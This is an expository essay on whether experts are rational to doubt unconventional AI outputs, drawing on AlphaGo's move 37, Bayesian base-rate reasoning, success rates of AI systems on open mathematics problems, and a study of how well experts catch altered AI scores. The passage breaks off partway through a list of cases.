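# Whether expert skepticism toward unconventional AI outputs is rationally justified

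## The question and the reasoning it calls for

Expert skepticism toward unconventional AI outputs is the tendency of specialists to treat such outputs as wrong until shown otherwise. An output is unconventional if it is an answer, method or action that competent experts would not have produced and would not expect to be right. An expert who meets one can reject it, rely on it or check it. Rejecting these outputs seems sensible because most have turned out to be errors, but experts who do so habitually also discard the correct ones that go beyond what they know. Whether the skepticism is rational depends on how often these outputs are wrong, how well experts can tell which ones are, and how much harm is done by rejecting a correct output or accepting a wrong one.

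### Move 37

The best-known case comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players know this kind of move well but normally play it closer to the edge.

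The blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) recounts that Michael Redmond, the professional player commentating in English, took the move for a transmission error. "It's a very strange move," he told viewers, and he admitted that he did not know whether it was good or bad. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, laughed and said he had thought it was a mistake. The Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity* reported both remarks. Lee left the room and took almost 16 minutes to answer, according to the same article, and he went on to lose the game.

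After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from AlphaGo, which had learned from a large collection of human games how likely a person was to play each move. It measures how rare a move is, not how good it is. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game four, which won him his only game. When Redmond went over that game, he became convinced that move 78 "didn't actually work" and had somehow provoked a fatal mistake, as Garlock (2016) reported the next day in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. A later analysis with KataGo, a stronger Go program, supports his view. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. The two moves were therefore equally unlikely for a human, but only one of them seems to have been sound.

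Later analysis suggests that Move 37 was a good move, though less exceptional than its fame implies. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would play the same move after first making one exchange of stones. In a comment under *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer adds that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes at that point, that Lee's reply was fine, and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. Garlock was wrong to see a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls the move "decisive" in *From games to biology and beyond*, but nothing in the programs' evaluations suggests that it won the game.

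Even if it had, that would not show that the commentators were unreasonable to doubt it. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain has made no error when it rains once. A fair judgment of Redmond's reaction depends on what he knew at the time, when he had a whole tradition of professional play to weigh against a handful of AlphaGo's games.

Move 37 is also a selected example, since people retell it because it worked. AlphaGo played several "strange" moves in game four too, and it lost (Yoon 2016, *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*). Its real error came at move 79, when it estimated its winning chances at around 70%. That estimate collapsed only at move 87, according to WFDD's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores Win Against Computer*. In game five, move 48 looked like a mistake to Redmond, but Hassabis's match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016),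 allowed that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". A viewer who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have done badly in game four.

A longer record is different evidence. In January 2017 AlphaGo played 60 games online under the name Master, and it regularly opened on the "3-3 point", close to the corner. Players at first thought the program had gone mad, but it won all 60 games, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). Those wins make it very hard to keep calling the opening a blunder, though they cannot prove it is the best one, since a strong enough player can win despite a slightly inferior start.

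Go is also unusual in that AlphaGo's move stayed on the board whatever Redmond thought of it, and everyone could see how the game ended. An engineer who discards an odd design, by contrast, usually never learns how it would have performed.

### Conclusions, methods and unreadable forms

AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised experts, who doubted that it was a good move. They had no reasons from AlphaGo to examine, and KataGo's developer thinks nobody could put useful ones into words, because the move rests on an overall feel for the position. When experts have a conclusion without the reasons behind it, they can compare it with what the field already knows, but often can do little else.

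When an AI uses a surprising method, an expert may find the conclusion believable but balk at the method. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) describes a mild example. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues had found cases suggesting that certain spaces in algebraic geometry settle into their limiting pattern much sooner than theory required. They set out to prove this with tools built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. For a simpler version of the problem, the system produced a proof that exposed a structure the mathematicians had not seen. Because they could follow the proof line by line, they did not need to find the approach natural to accept it.

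Some outputs come in a form that experts cannot read at first. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians wanted to find large values of a quantity that describes how complicated the relations between different shufflings of a deck of cards can be. They asked a DeepMind researcher to run AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs and improves them over many rounds, and it returned about 50 lines of code. The mathematicians made headway in working out what the code did when Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of two. In those cases the shufflings formed enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which none of the group had been looking for. Geordie Williamson, one of the five, said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

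Until the group deciphered the code, there was no claim to disbelieve. A mathematician who threw the code away at the start would have lost the result without forming an opinion of it. Once the group could read the code, they had a surprising claim that could be proved or refuted like any other.

### What rejecting an output can mean

The word "reject" covers several acts. An expert can disbelieve an output, which means giving it a low probability of being correct, or decline to act on it. Where developers use expert verdicts to grade or train a system, an expert can also mark the output down.

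Believing an AI output is different from being willing to act on it. A doctor may think that an unusual dose recommended by an AI system is probably right and still refuse to give it, because the patient could die if it is wrong. An expert can also reject an output and still use parts of it. Quanta Magazine describes how Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT in 2025 to work on whether a widely used optimization technique always converges to the best value, a question open since 1983. The model "kept giving me incorrect proofs", he said, and he was right to disbelieve them. But the steps before each error were often correct and useful, so he kept those, fed them back into the model and, after several days, had a proof.

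Grading an AI output as wrong can affect more people than declining to use it, because developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. A doctor who leaves a recommendation unused affects one patient, whereas a doctor who grades it as wrong pushes the system away from answers of that type for everyone who uses it later. If the doctor simply could not confirm the recommendation, a grade of "wrong" gives the system false feedback. AlphaGo avoided this problem later in its training because, after starting with human games, it learned from winning and losing against itself. If DeepMind had rewarded it for commentators' approval, move 37 would presumably have counted against it.

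However, a grader can have good reason to mark down an answer without disbelieving it. A teacher may take marks off a correct answer that comes without working, so that the student shows the working next time. A grader of AI outputs could reasonably do the same. A good reason for grading an output harshly may therefore be a poor reason for disbelieving it, and people who argue over whether experts should "reject" odd outputs can easily mean different things by the word.

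### Bayes' rule and the two errors

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds: if 10 outputs in a group are correct for every 90 that are wrong, the odds of being correct are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Write E for a piece of evidence and read the upright bar as "given". Then

P(correct | E) / P(wrong | E) = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [P(E | correct) / P(E | wrong)]

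The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after taking the evidence into account. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before taking it into account. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the evidence is if the output is correct than if it is wrong.

In an invented example, an expert receives 100 unconventional outputs, of which 10 are correct and 90 are wrong. She reads each one quickly for flaws and finds none in 8 of the correct outputs and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 26 outputs that pass, 8 are correct, or about 31%. The same result follows from the odds. A correct output is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one (80% versus 20%), so passing raises the odds that an output is correct from 1:9 to 4:9. An output that passes an expert's inspection can still be more likely wrong than right, because so many of the outputs were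 wrong to begin with.

If she finds an apparent flaw, the likelihood ratio is 20% over 80%, or one quarter. The odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability just under 3%.

An expert who accepts the AI outputs that pass her review and rejects the rest can err by relying on a wrong output (a false acceptance) or by turning down a correct one (a false rejection).

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
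| **Expert accepts** | Correct acceptance: 8 | False acceptance: 18 |
| **Expert rejects** | False rejection: 2 | Correct rejection: 72 |

The expert is right about 80 of the 100 outputs. A colleague who rejects all 100 without reading them is right about 90, so he makes fewer errors, although he rejects every correct output. She accepts 8 correct outputs that he rejects, but also 18 wrong ones. Her policy is therefore better only if a false rejection does more than two and a quarter times as much harm as a false acceptance. Choosing between the policies requires weighing these harms as well as the probabilities.

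### The case for doubt and the case against it

Someone who defends expert skepticism can happily grant that AI systems are sometimes brilliant. The defence rests on proportions. There are far more ways to be wrong than to be right, and a field's conventions embody a good deal of trial and error by people who tried the alternatives and dropped them. If an expert knows only that an output breaks with those conventions, a mistake is the better bet. Mathematicians who are enthusiastic about AI provide some of the testimony. In Quanta Magazine the Fields medallist Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", and Williamson says of his own quick experiments that "most of the time it doesn't work". (Both were speaking of the models available by early 2026, and the proportion need not stay where it was.)

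Checking unconventional outputs also takes experts away from other work. If a proper check takes a day and one such output in ten is correct, each discovery takes an average of ten days. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta that many researchers decide not to talk to a model if everything it says is "kind of wrong". He perseveres, but finds the errors peculiar because no trained person would make so many elementary mistakes while also producing subtle and original ideas. This makes it less reliable to judge the difficult part of an argument by the care taken over the easy part, as experts do with each other.

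Opponents of skepticism argue that a system can add to what an expert knows only where its answers differ from hers, since an answer she would have given anyway can at most save time. If she substitutes her own judgment every time they differ, the two together perform exactly as she would alone, however good the system becomes. Expertise can even be an obstacle. Google credited AlphaGo with finding moves that humans "have been trained not to play". In the example, suppose the expert's reading raises an alarm at 8 of the 10 correct outputs and 72 of the 90 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her alarm carries no information. Opponents expect something like this wherever a system has clearly overtaken the people who judge it, and there the most valuable answers would be ones that those people reject.

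That argument depends on the word "wherever". In Go, the results of games show who is stronger. Even so, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asked after only two games who was left to verify the human commentators' opinions besides AlphaGo itself, and most fields have no such results to check against. An AI can also be superior in only some parts of a field. KataGo's developer says that professionals still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, while nobody beats the programs at long-range judgment. A professional might then be sensible to doubt an odd move in a close fight but foolish to doubt one like move 37.

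The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 90 are mistakes, as the skeptic expects, and the other 10 include anything the experts could not have found themselves, as the opponent expects. How to treat the next unconventional output depends first on whether the true share of correct ones is close to 10 in 100.

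## Estimating how often unconventional outputs are wrong

The figure of ten correct outputs in 100 was made up. An expert who wants a measured figure needs a base rate, the share of comparable outputs that proved correct when properly checked. Most fields have no such counts, but mathematics does. Since late 2025, several groups have run AI systems on hundreds or thousands of open problems and reported how many attempts failed, and mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof works.

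Claimed solutions to open problems are a fair but imperfect stand-in for unconventional outputs. When experts have seriously tried and failed to solve a problem, a correct solution must contain something they missed. But many problems are open only because hardly anyone has tried them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problems that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them had been a question in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

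### What to count

The reference class is the group of past outputs from which an expert takes a base rate. Any output belongs to many classes. A proof by Gemini of a conjecture about prime numbers is an AI answer, an AI proof, a claimed solution to an open problem and the product of one particular version of Gemini, and each of these classes may have a different success rate. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer past cases, sometimes none. No formula gives the best compromise. A sensible approach is to start with the narrowest class that someone has counted properly, then ask whether the present output is more or less likely to be correct than others in that class.

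The base rate also depends on whether one counts correct answers as a share of all the problems a system attempted, the solutions it presented as finished, or the results someone chose to publish.

Announcements of AI solutions often omit how many problems were attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had given the cost of each solution but not the number of problems on which it had spent as much without success. The announcement would have been the same whether the ten successes came from 20 attempts or 20,000.

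### Seven hundred open problems

The fullest count comes from Google DeepMind. In December 2025 its researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematical agent built on Gemini, on 700 problems listed as open in an online database kept by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester. The problems, left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, vary widely in difficulty.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, narrowed down the answers in stages. An AI verifier read the draft proofs and kept those that looked sound, which left candidate solutions to 212 problems. Human mathematicians then checked whether each proof was valid, whether it answered the question Erdős had meant, and whether anyone had already published the answer. Grading in stages saves specialists a lot of work, because they don't have to search decades of literature for earlier versions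 of an invalid proof.

The mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of the 212 candidates. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the intended question.

The other 50 proofs were valid but answered questions nobody had meant to ask. A problem in a database may omit a condition its author thought obvious, or use an ambiguous term, and a system that takes the wording literally can then prove something trivial. For example, the equation x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, which is hard to prove. If the author forgets the word "positive", y can be zero and x can equal z, which gives infinitely many solutions.

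Sometimes even specialists cannot say which reading of a problem is right. Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of certain sets of whole numbers, roughly how thickly they are spread, and mathematicians define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that another AI system disproved the statement under one definition, proved it under another and left it open under a third.

Feng and colleagues revised their paper twice within a week of posting it. The third version, dated 5 February 2026, reclassified the solution to problem 935 as a rediscovery of an earlier result. The total remained 13, with five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. They concluded that the problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

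The same run of the same system therefore gives success rates anywhere from 0.7% to 100%:

| Denominator | Valid proof | Valid and on the intended question | Also apparently new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 problems attempted | 9.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 200 candidates graded | 31.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 13 answers reported as meaningful | 100% | 100% | 38% |

Aletheia failed on 98% of the problems, but all 13 of the answers it was credited with were right, so a skeptic and an enthusiast can both cite accurate figures. The choice of figure matters more than chance. If the 200 candidates were a random sample, the usual 95% interval around 6.5% would run from about 3.5% to 11%, which is narrow compared with the range in the table.

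Whether the 50 valid but irrelevant proofs count as failures depends on what is being judged. They are failures for someone who wanted the problem solved, which makes the failure rate among the graded candidates 93.5%. But an expert who declared one of them invalid would be mistaken, so the failure rate for judging that kind of disbelief is 68.5%.

### A release with few withdrawals

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had set the model, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

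The 372 problems are 9.3% of the 4,000, but not all of them were completely solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 234 of the 4,000, or 5.9%. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The company's models are unlikely to have become that much worse, so OpenAI probably used different problems or a different standard for counting one as solved.

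The error rate seems tiny if one counts only the published manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722, or 0.4%, a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. Because the same error caused all three withdrawals, they are not independent failures. A single error could invalidate many more papers, since some of the most important results in the release depend on others in it.

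OpenAI keeps a log of corrections alongside the manuscripts. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 further proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Withdrawals and repairs then totaled 17, or 2.4% of the manuscripts if each affected a single manuscript.

These percentages are lower limits on the share of manuscripts with errors. One paper in the collection is 199 pages long, and mathematicians could not have read all 722 closely in four days. A manuscript that nobody has examined counts as a success in the 0.4% figure, just like one that has survived a hostile reading.

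OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, for 42% of the problems in the release. This kind of check, known as formal verification, would have caught the sign error but not the fault in Aletheia's 50 irrelevant proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a computer can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that this statement is the intended problem. Checking the statement is often much easier than checking the proof. For example, the release includes a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

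Aletheia's 68.5% rate of flawed candidates and OpenAI's 0.4% rate of withdrawn papers do not show that OpenAI's model is more than a hundred times as reliable. The first rate covers the candidates Aletheia gave to its human graders, while the second covers only the papers OpenAI decided to release. Comparing the two systems would require knowing how many of its model's solutions OpenAI rejected before release, and OpenAI's announcement does not include that number.

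### How a filter changes the rate

A system that solves few problems can still be very reliable when it does offer a solution. The clearest example is FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Bloom built with Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI. Bloom picked 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered among the most interesting and difficult. Each AI model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the four other models settled none.

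GPT-6 Astra failed on 97% of the conjectures, but both proofs that the checker accepted were correct. In the other 66 attempts, it used up its budget without producing an accepted proof. An expert who doubted the two proofs because of the 97% failure rate would be mistaken, because none of those failures was an accepted proof that turned out to be wrong.

Bayes' rule connects the two rates. Let s be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of correct attempts that get through the filter, and b the share of wrong ones that get through. Then

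share correct among solutions put forward = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

In FrontierMath Erdős, b is zero, so the result is 100% however small s is. At the other extreme, a system that puts forward everything it writes has a and b both equal to 1, so the result is s.

Aletheia lies in between. If we exclude the 12 candidates without a firm verdict and count every problem for which it offered no candidate as a wrong attempt that the verifier rejected, 63 of 688 attempts were valid, and the verifier passed 137 of the 625 wrong ones, about 22%. If it discarded no valid proofs, passing the verifier raised the odds of validity from about 1:10 to about 1:2.2. That is a likelihood ratio of 4.6, close to the 4 for the expert's quick reading in the earlier example. If the verifier did discard some valid proofs, the true ratio is lower.

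The same filter gives very different results on easier and harder problems. Suppose it passes every valid proof and 22% of invalid ones. If 30% of attempts are valid, 66% of the proofs it passes will be valid, but if only 1% are, that share falls to about 4%. A filter that seems trustworthy on routine questions can therefore be nearly useless on famous ones.

Bolzano, an open-source system developed mainly at Charles University in Prague, had a more selective filter. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (*Bolzano*, 2026) used AI to extract open questions from research papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science, then ran the system on about 3,800 of them without human guidance. Language models wrote the proofs, criticised them and screened the results, selecting 485 as promising. The researchers estimate that 214 of these solved the problem, or 5.6% of the questions and 44% of the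 promising outputs.

Those estimates rest partly on the judgment of language models, although feedback from the original papers' authors suggested that the estimates were reasonable. The researchers applied a stricter standard to one of the four collections, which contained 420 questions from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged 41 outputs as promising, and the researchers counted only the four that they had checked carefully and that the papers' authors had confirmed. In two of those four cases, the authors reviewed the main idea but not the whole proof. The success rate was about 10% of the promising outputs and 1% of the questions. Both figures are minimums, since an unconfirmed output may still be right.

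Nobody systematically reviewed the 3,315 outputs that Bolzano did not flag, and Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that the screening can miss useful work. So the 5.6% could be too low, and the number of correct solutions that the filter discarded is unknown.

### When every answer gets a referee

The First Proof project avoided that gap by having experts grade everything. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so that an AI system cannot look up the answer. The first round, though, held in February 2026, was open to anyone and had no formal grading. One of the organisers told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that AI systems solved "somewhere around six to eight" of the ten problems. The count was uncertain because some of the solutions were, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, almost impossible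 to vet. Base rates tend to omit such outputs because no one can mark them right or wrong.

For the next round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. They obtained 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault left one system an answer short. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions in June without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution, and the organisers used their reports to grade it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two grades.

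A problem counted as solved if any one of the four systems succeeded, so the result of seven out of ten overstates the share of solutions that were good. If only one system had succeeded on each of the seven problems, 7 of the 39 solutions would have passed, or 18%. The actual share was higher, since three systems solved Problem 2. It was still below 70%, since even the best system got only six or seven of the ten problems "basically right", as Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put it.

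First Proof also has some evidence on unconventional solutions. One system solved Problem 5, on equations that involve randomness, with a new approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Solutions to two other problems contained novel arguments. But Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published work. All three correct solutions to Problem 2 adapted a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question.

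This suggests that an average success rate probably overstates how often the strangest-looking outputs are correct, since conventional solutions make up much of the average. But the adjustment should depend on the problem. If experts have spent decades trying the standard methods on a conjecture, a proof by those methods is suspicious, and a correct proof will probably look odd somewhere.

### The rate for an unsolicited proof

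Suppose a stranger emails a specialist in combinatorics an AI-written proof of an open problem in her field. How likely should she think the proof is to be correct before she reads it?

An expert who receives an AI-generated proof from a stranger should start from the share of correct answers among solutions that a system put forward, before anyone had vetted them. The share of problems that AI systems solve is the wrong base rate, because most of the failures in it are attempts that produced nothing to send, and she already knows that this attempt produced a proof. Using the share of published results that survive scrutiny is a more dangerous mistake. Before OpenAI or Google DeepMind publishes a proof, the company has usually had the chance to check it, discard it or choose a better one, whereas the stranger may be unable to follow the argument at all.

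The figures for that share range from a measured 6.5% for Aletheia to an estimated 44% for Bolzano, if an answer must address the intended question to count. The lower end fits her case better. Bolzano's screening compared each promising claim with the paper that posed the question, and a stranger may not have done that. People are also more likely to write to a specialist about a well-known problem than an obscure one, and fewer attempts on well-known problems succeed. One chance in ten is a defensible starting point for a proof that comes from a system of roughly that generation and has been checked only by the AI. This is a rough estimate, and a newer system may deserve a much higher one.

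She should adjust this figure based on details in the email. If the sender attaches a Lean proof and the formal statement matches the problem, she has very little reason to doubt the result. If he says he ran a system on 500 problems and is writing to 30 specialists about the 30 proofs it produced, she learns something useful about how the proofs were selected. The 470 failures alone should not make her doubt the proof she received, because her estimate should depend on how many of the 30 are right. She should also ask whether another specialist has already checked one of them.

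A journal editor who receives a paper that a mathematician has read closely and signed needs a different reference class. So does an investor deciding whether to pay for 1,000 more attempts, for whom the share of problems solved is the right figure. Adamczewski and Bloom use it to calculate that, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

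It is tempting to arrange these results by date and read off how fast AI is improving. This is what comes out:

| Project | Date | Problems | Solved, per problem attempted | Correct, per solution put forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia (Feng and colleagues) | December 2025 | 700 listed as open, many of them obscure | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| First Proof, second batch (Abouzaid and colleagues) | May–June 2026 | 10 solved but unpublished | 70%, by at least one of four systems | Below 70% |
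| Bolzano (Zámečník and colleagues) | 2026 | 3,800 taken from papers | 5.6%, estimated | 44%, estimated |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra (Adamczewski and Bloom) | After August 2026 | 68 chosen as hard and interesting | 2.9% | 100% of those the checker accepted |
| OpenAI's release (Leech and colleagues) | October 2026 | About 4,000 | 5.9% | No figure |

AI's success rate per problem was high in June and much lower by the autumn, but much of the difference comes from the problems, so the rates are not a reliable measure of how AI's ability changed. Every First Proof problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, so each was certainly solvable. The organisers had tested the problems on several AI models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten that were kept. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty when he chose his 68 conjectures, and some may stay open for another century.

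Definitions of success also differ. The First Proof referees passed solutions that needed minor corrections, while a Lean proof with one small gap scores nothing. Budget limits affected the score too. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931, but the attempt cost $405, which was over budget, so it did not count. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. It settled two of those five in only one of three attempts, so luck also affected the score.

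Even figures from a single project can mislead. In Bolzano's experiments, 36% of the promising outputs on questions from recent preprints counted as solutions, compared with 70% on questions from earlier conference papers. The second set of runs used a newer model, which might explain the higher rate. But it also used different questions and half as many rounds of work, and no one ran the older model on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that test scores and solutions to open research problems are different achievements, "rather than successive levels on a single capability scale".

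Measuring a trend requires holding the problems, the budget and the standard of proof fixed while the system changes, as FrontierMath Erdős does for five models. Its 68 conjectures also show how quickly a failure rate can go out of date. In August, no AI system had solved any part of the collection. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the conjectures, a quarter, as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. The 17 include solutions by anyone, on any budget, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's two. But an expert who still assumed in November that AI fails on 97% of such conjectures would have been relying on a figure for one model with a $300 budget.

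### Fields without proofs

The percentages do not carry over to medicine, engineering or law. Developers can train a system on mathematics with automatic checks, which may make it more reliable there than in other fields. But the problems in these counts were much harder than most questions a doctor or engineer asks, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

The choice of denominator matters in other fields too. A hospital that hears of ten striking diagnoses by an AI system should ask how many diagnoses the system offered and who picked the ten. Valid answers to the wrong question are also likely to be a problem elsewhere, perhaps a bigger one, because a request to design a cheaper bridge or a safer treatment leaves far more unstated than a mathematical conjecture does. Even with conjectures, which are about as precise as questions can be, 50 of Aletheia's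 63 valid proofs did not answer the intended question.

Wrong answers are harder to filter out outside mathematics. A proof checker can bring the share that get through close to zero, so even a system that nearly always fails can be worth consulting. Software comes closest, because programmers can run a program or try to reproduce a reported flaw, as the volunteers behind the data-transfer tool curl do with AI-written security reports. There is no comparable test for a prediction about a patient's next ten years. Without a filter, the solutions put forward are only as good as the average attempt.

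The base rates also become less trustworthy. When there is no proof, the people who grade an unusual recommendation often have to rely on their own opinion of it. Suppose 20 of 100 unusual treatment plans would work, and a panel of doctors approves half of those and 5% of the rest. The panel approves 10 good plans and 4 bad ones, so it records a success rate of 14% when the true rate is 20%. The next doctor who looks up the base rate will take the 14% as independent support for her doubts, although it already reflects the panel's doubts.

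## Weighing the expert's own sense that the output is wrong

When nobody can prove an output right or wrong, an expert's reaction to it may be the best evidence available. She can treat her sense that the output is wrong like a positive result on a medical test. Like the test, her judgment has a hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she objects to, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs she objects to. She needs to know both, because someone who objects to every output has a perfect hit rate but also objects to every correct output.

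### How well experts spot an AI's errors

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates in *EduPanel*. The EduPanel AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes.

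On average, the experts objected to 44% of the 26 altered scores and to 10% of the 80 scores that the researchers considered correct. An objection therefore had a likelihood ratio of 4.4 in favour of the score being wrong.

Suppose an expert with these rates reviews 100 outputs, of which 30 are correct. She objects to about 31 of the 70 wrong ones and to 3 of the correct ones, so 91% of the outputs she objects to are wrong. If 90 of the 100 are correct, she objects to four or five of the 10 wrong ones and to 9 of the correct ones, and only 33% of her objections are justified. She has not become any worse at her job. In general, if s is the share of outputs that are correct, h her hit rate and f her false-alarm rate, then

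P(wrong | she objects) = (1 − s)·h / ((1 − s)·h + s·f)

| Share of outputs that are correct | Chance of being wrong if she objects | Chance of being wrong if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 85% |
| 30% | 91% | 59% |
| 50% | 81% | 38% |
| 90% | 33% | 6% |

Once more than about 81% of outputs are correct, an objection is more likely to be mistaken than justified. An expert whose objections to an early system were nearly always right would be neglecting the base rate if she kept trusting them with a much better system. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe the opposite mistake. For example, a user who hears that an AI detects 95% of cases of a disease might take a positive result as 95% certain, however rare the disease is. Excessive trust and excessive doubt can both come from looking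 only at how good the evidence is and ignoring how common errors were to begin with.

The table's last column shows that these experts let more than half of the altered scores pass, so their lack of objection is weak evidence that a score is unaltered.

The figure of 4.4 can't be assumed to hold for cancer scans or proofs. The study concerned teaching videos, on which the experts often disagreed with one another, and a single researcher who had read the AI's comments decided which scores were correct. The hit rate also depended on the size of the error. Experts objected to 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An AI's own mistakes may be subtler than an altered number. The study illustrates the calculation, but applying it elsewhere requires measuring the two rates again.

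### Counting the same surprise twice

Another limitation is that the 10% false-alarm rate comes from fairly ordinary correct scores, so it is a poor guide to unconventional outputs. Nearly all experts will object to an unconventional output at first sight, whether or not it is correct, so their objection is very weak evidence that it is wrong.

Suppose an expert accepts the rough estimate from the previous section that one unsolicited AI proof in ten is correct. She opens the proof, finds the approach bizarre and applies a likelihood ratio of 4.4 against it, which lowers the chance that it is correct to about 2.5%. But if bizarre approaches are typical of the proofs behind the estimate, she has counted the strangeness twice. In that case, to go below 10% she needs evidence that distinguishes wrong strange proofs from correct ones, such as a step that fails.

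Asking colleagues can create the same problem. Suppose 90% of a system's outputs are correct and three experts object to one of them. If they reached their views independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 4.4³, or about 85, and the probability that the output is wrong is about 90%. If all three object because they learned the same rule from the same textbook, the second and third objections add no evidence, and the probability is still 33%.

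EduPanel documents a case of experts missing the same error. The narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts, scoring on their own, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One admitted not knowing enough to judge it. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 items on which the AI's well-supported judgment differed from the experts' average and seemed closer to the truth, though they caution that some may be matters of opinion.

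### When the expert has an answer of her own

Often an expert does more than object. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis usually has another in mind, and then the question is how often each of them is right. Let p be the share of cases that the AI gets right and q the share that the expert gets right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the AI's failure on a case makes the expert no more likely to fail on it. Assume also that when both are wrong, they never give the same wrong answer. They can then disagree in three ways:

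- The AI is right and the expert is wrong, with probability p(1 − q).
- The expert is right and the AI is wrong, with probability q(1 − p).
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

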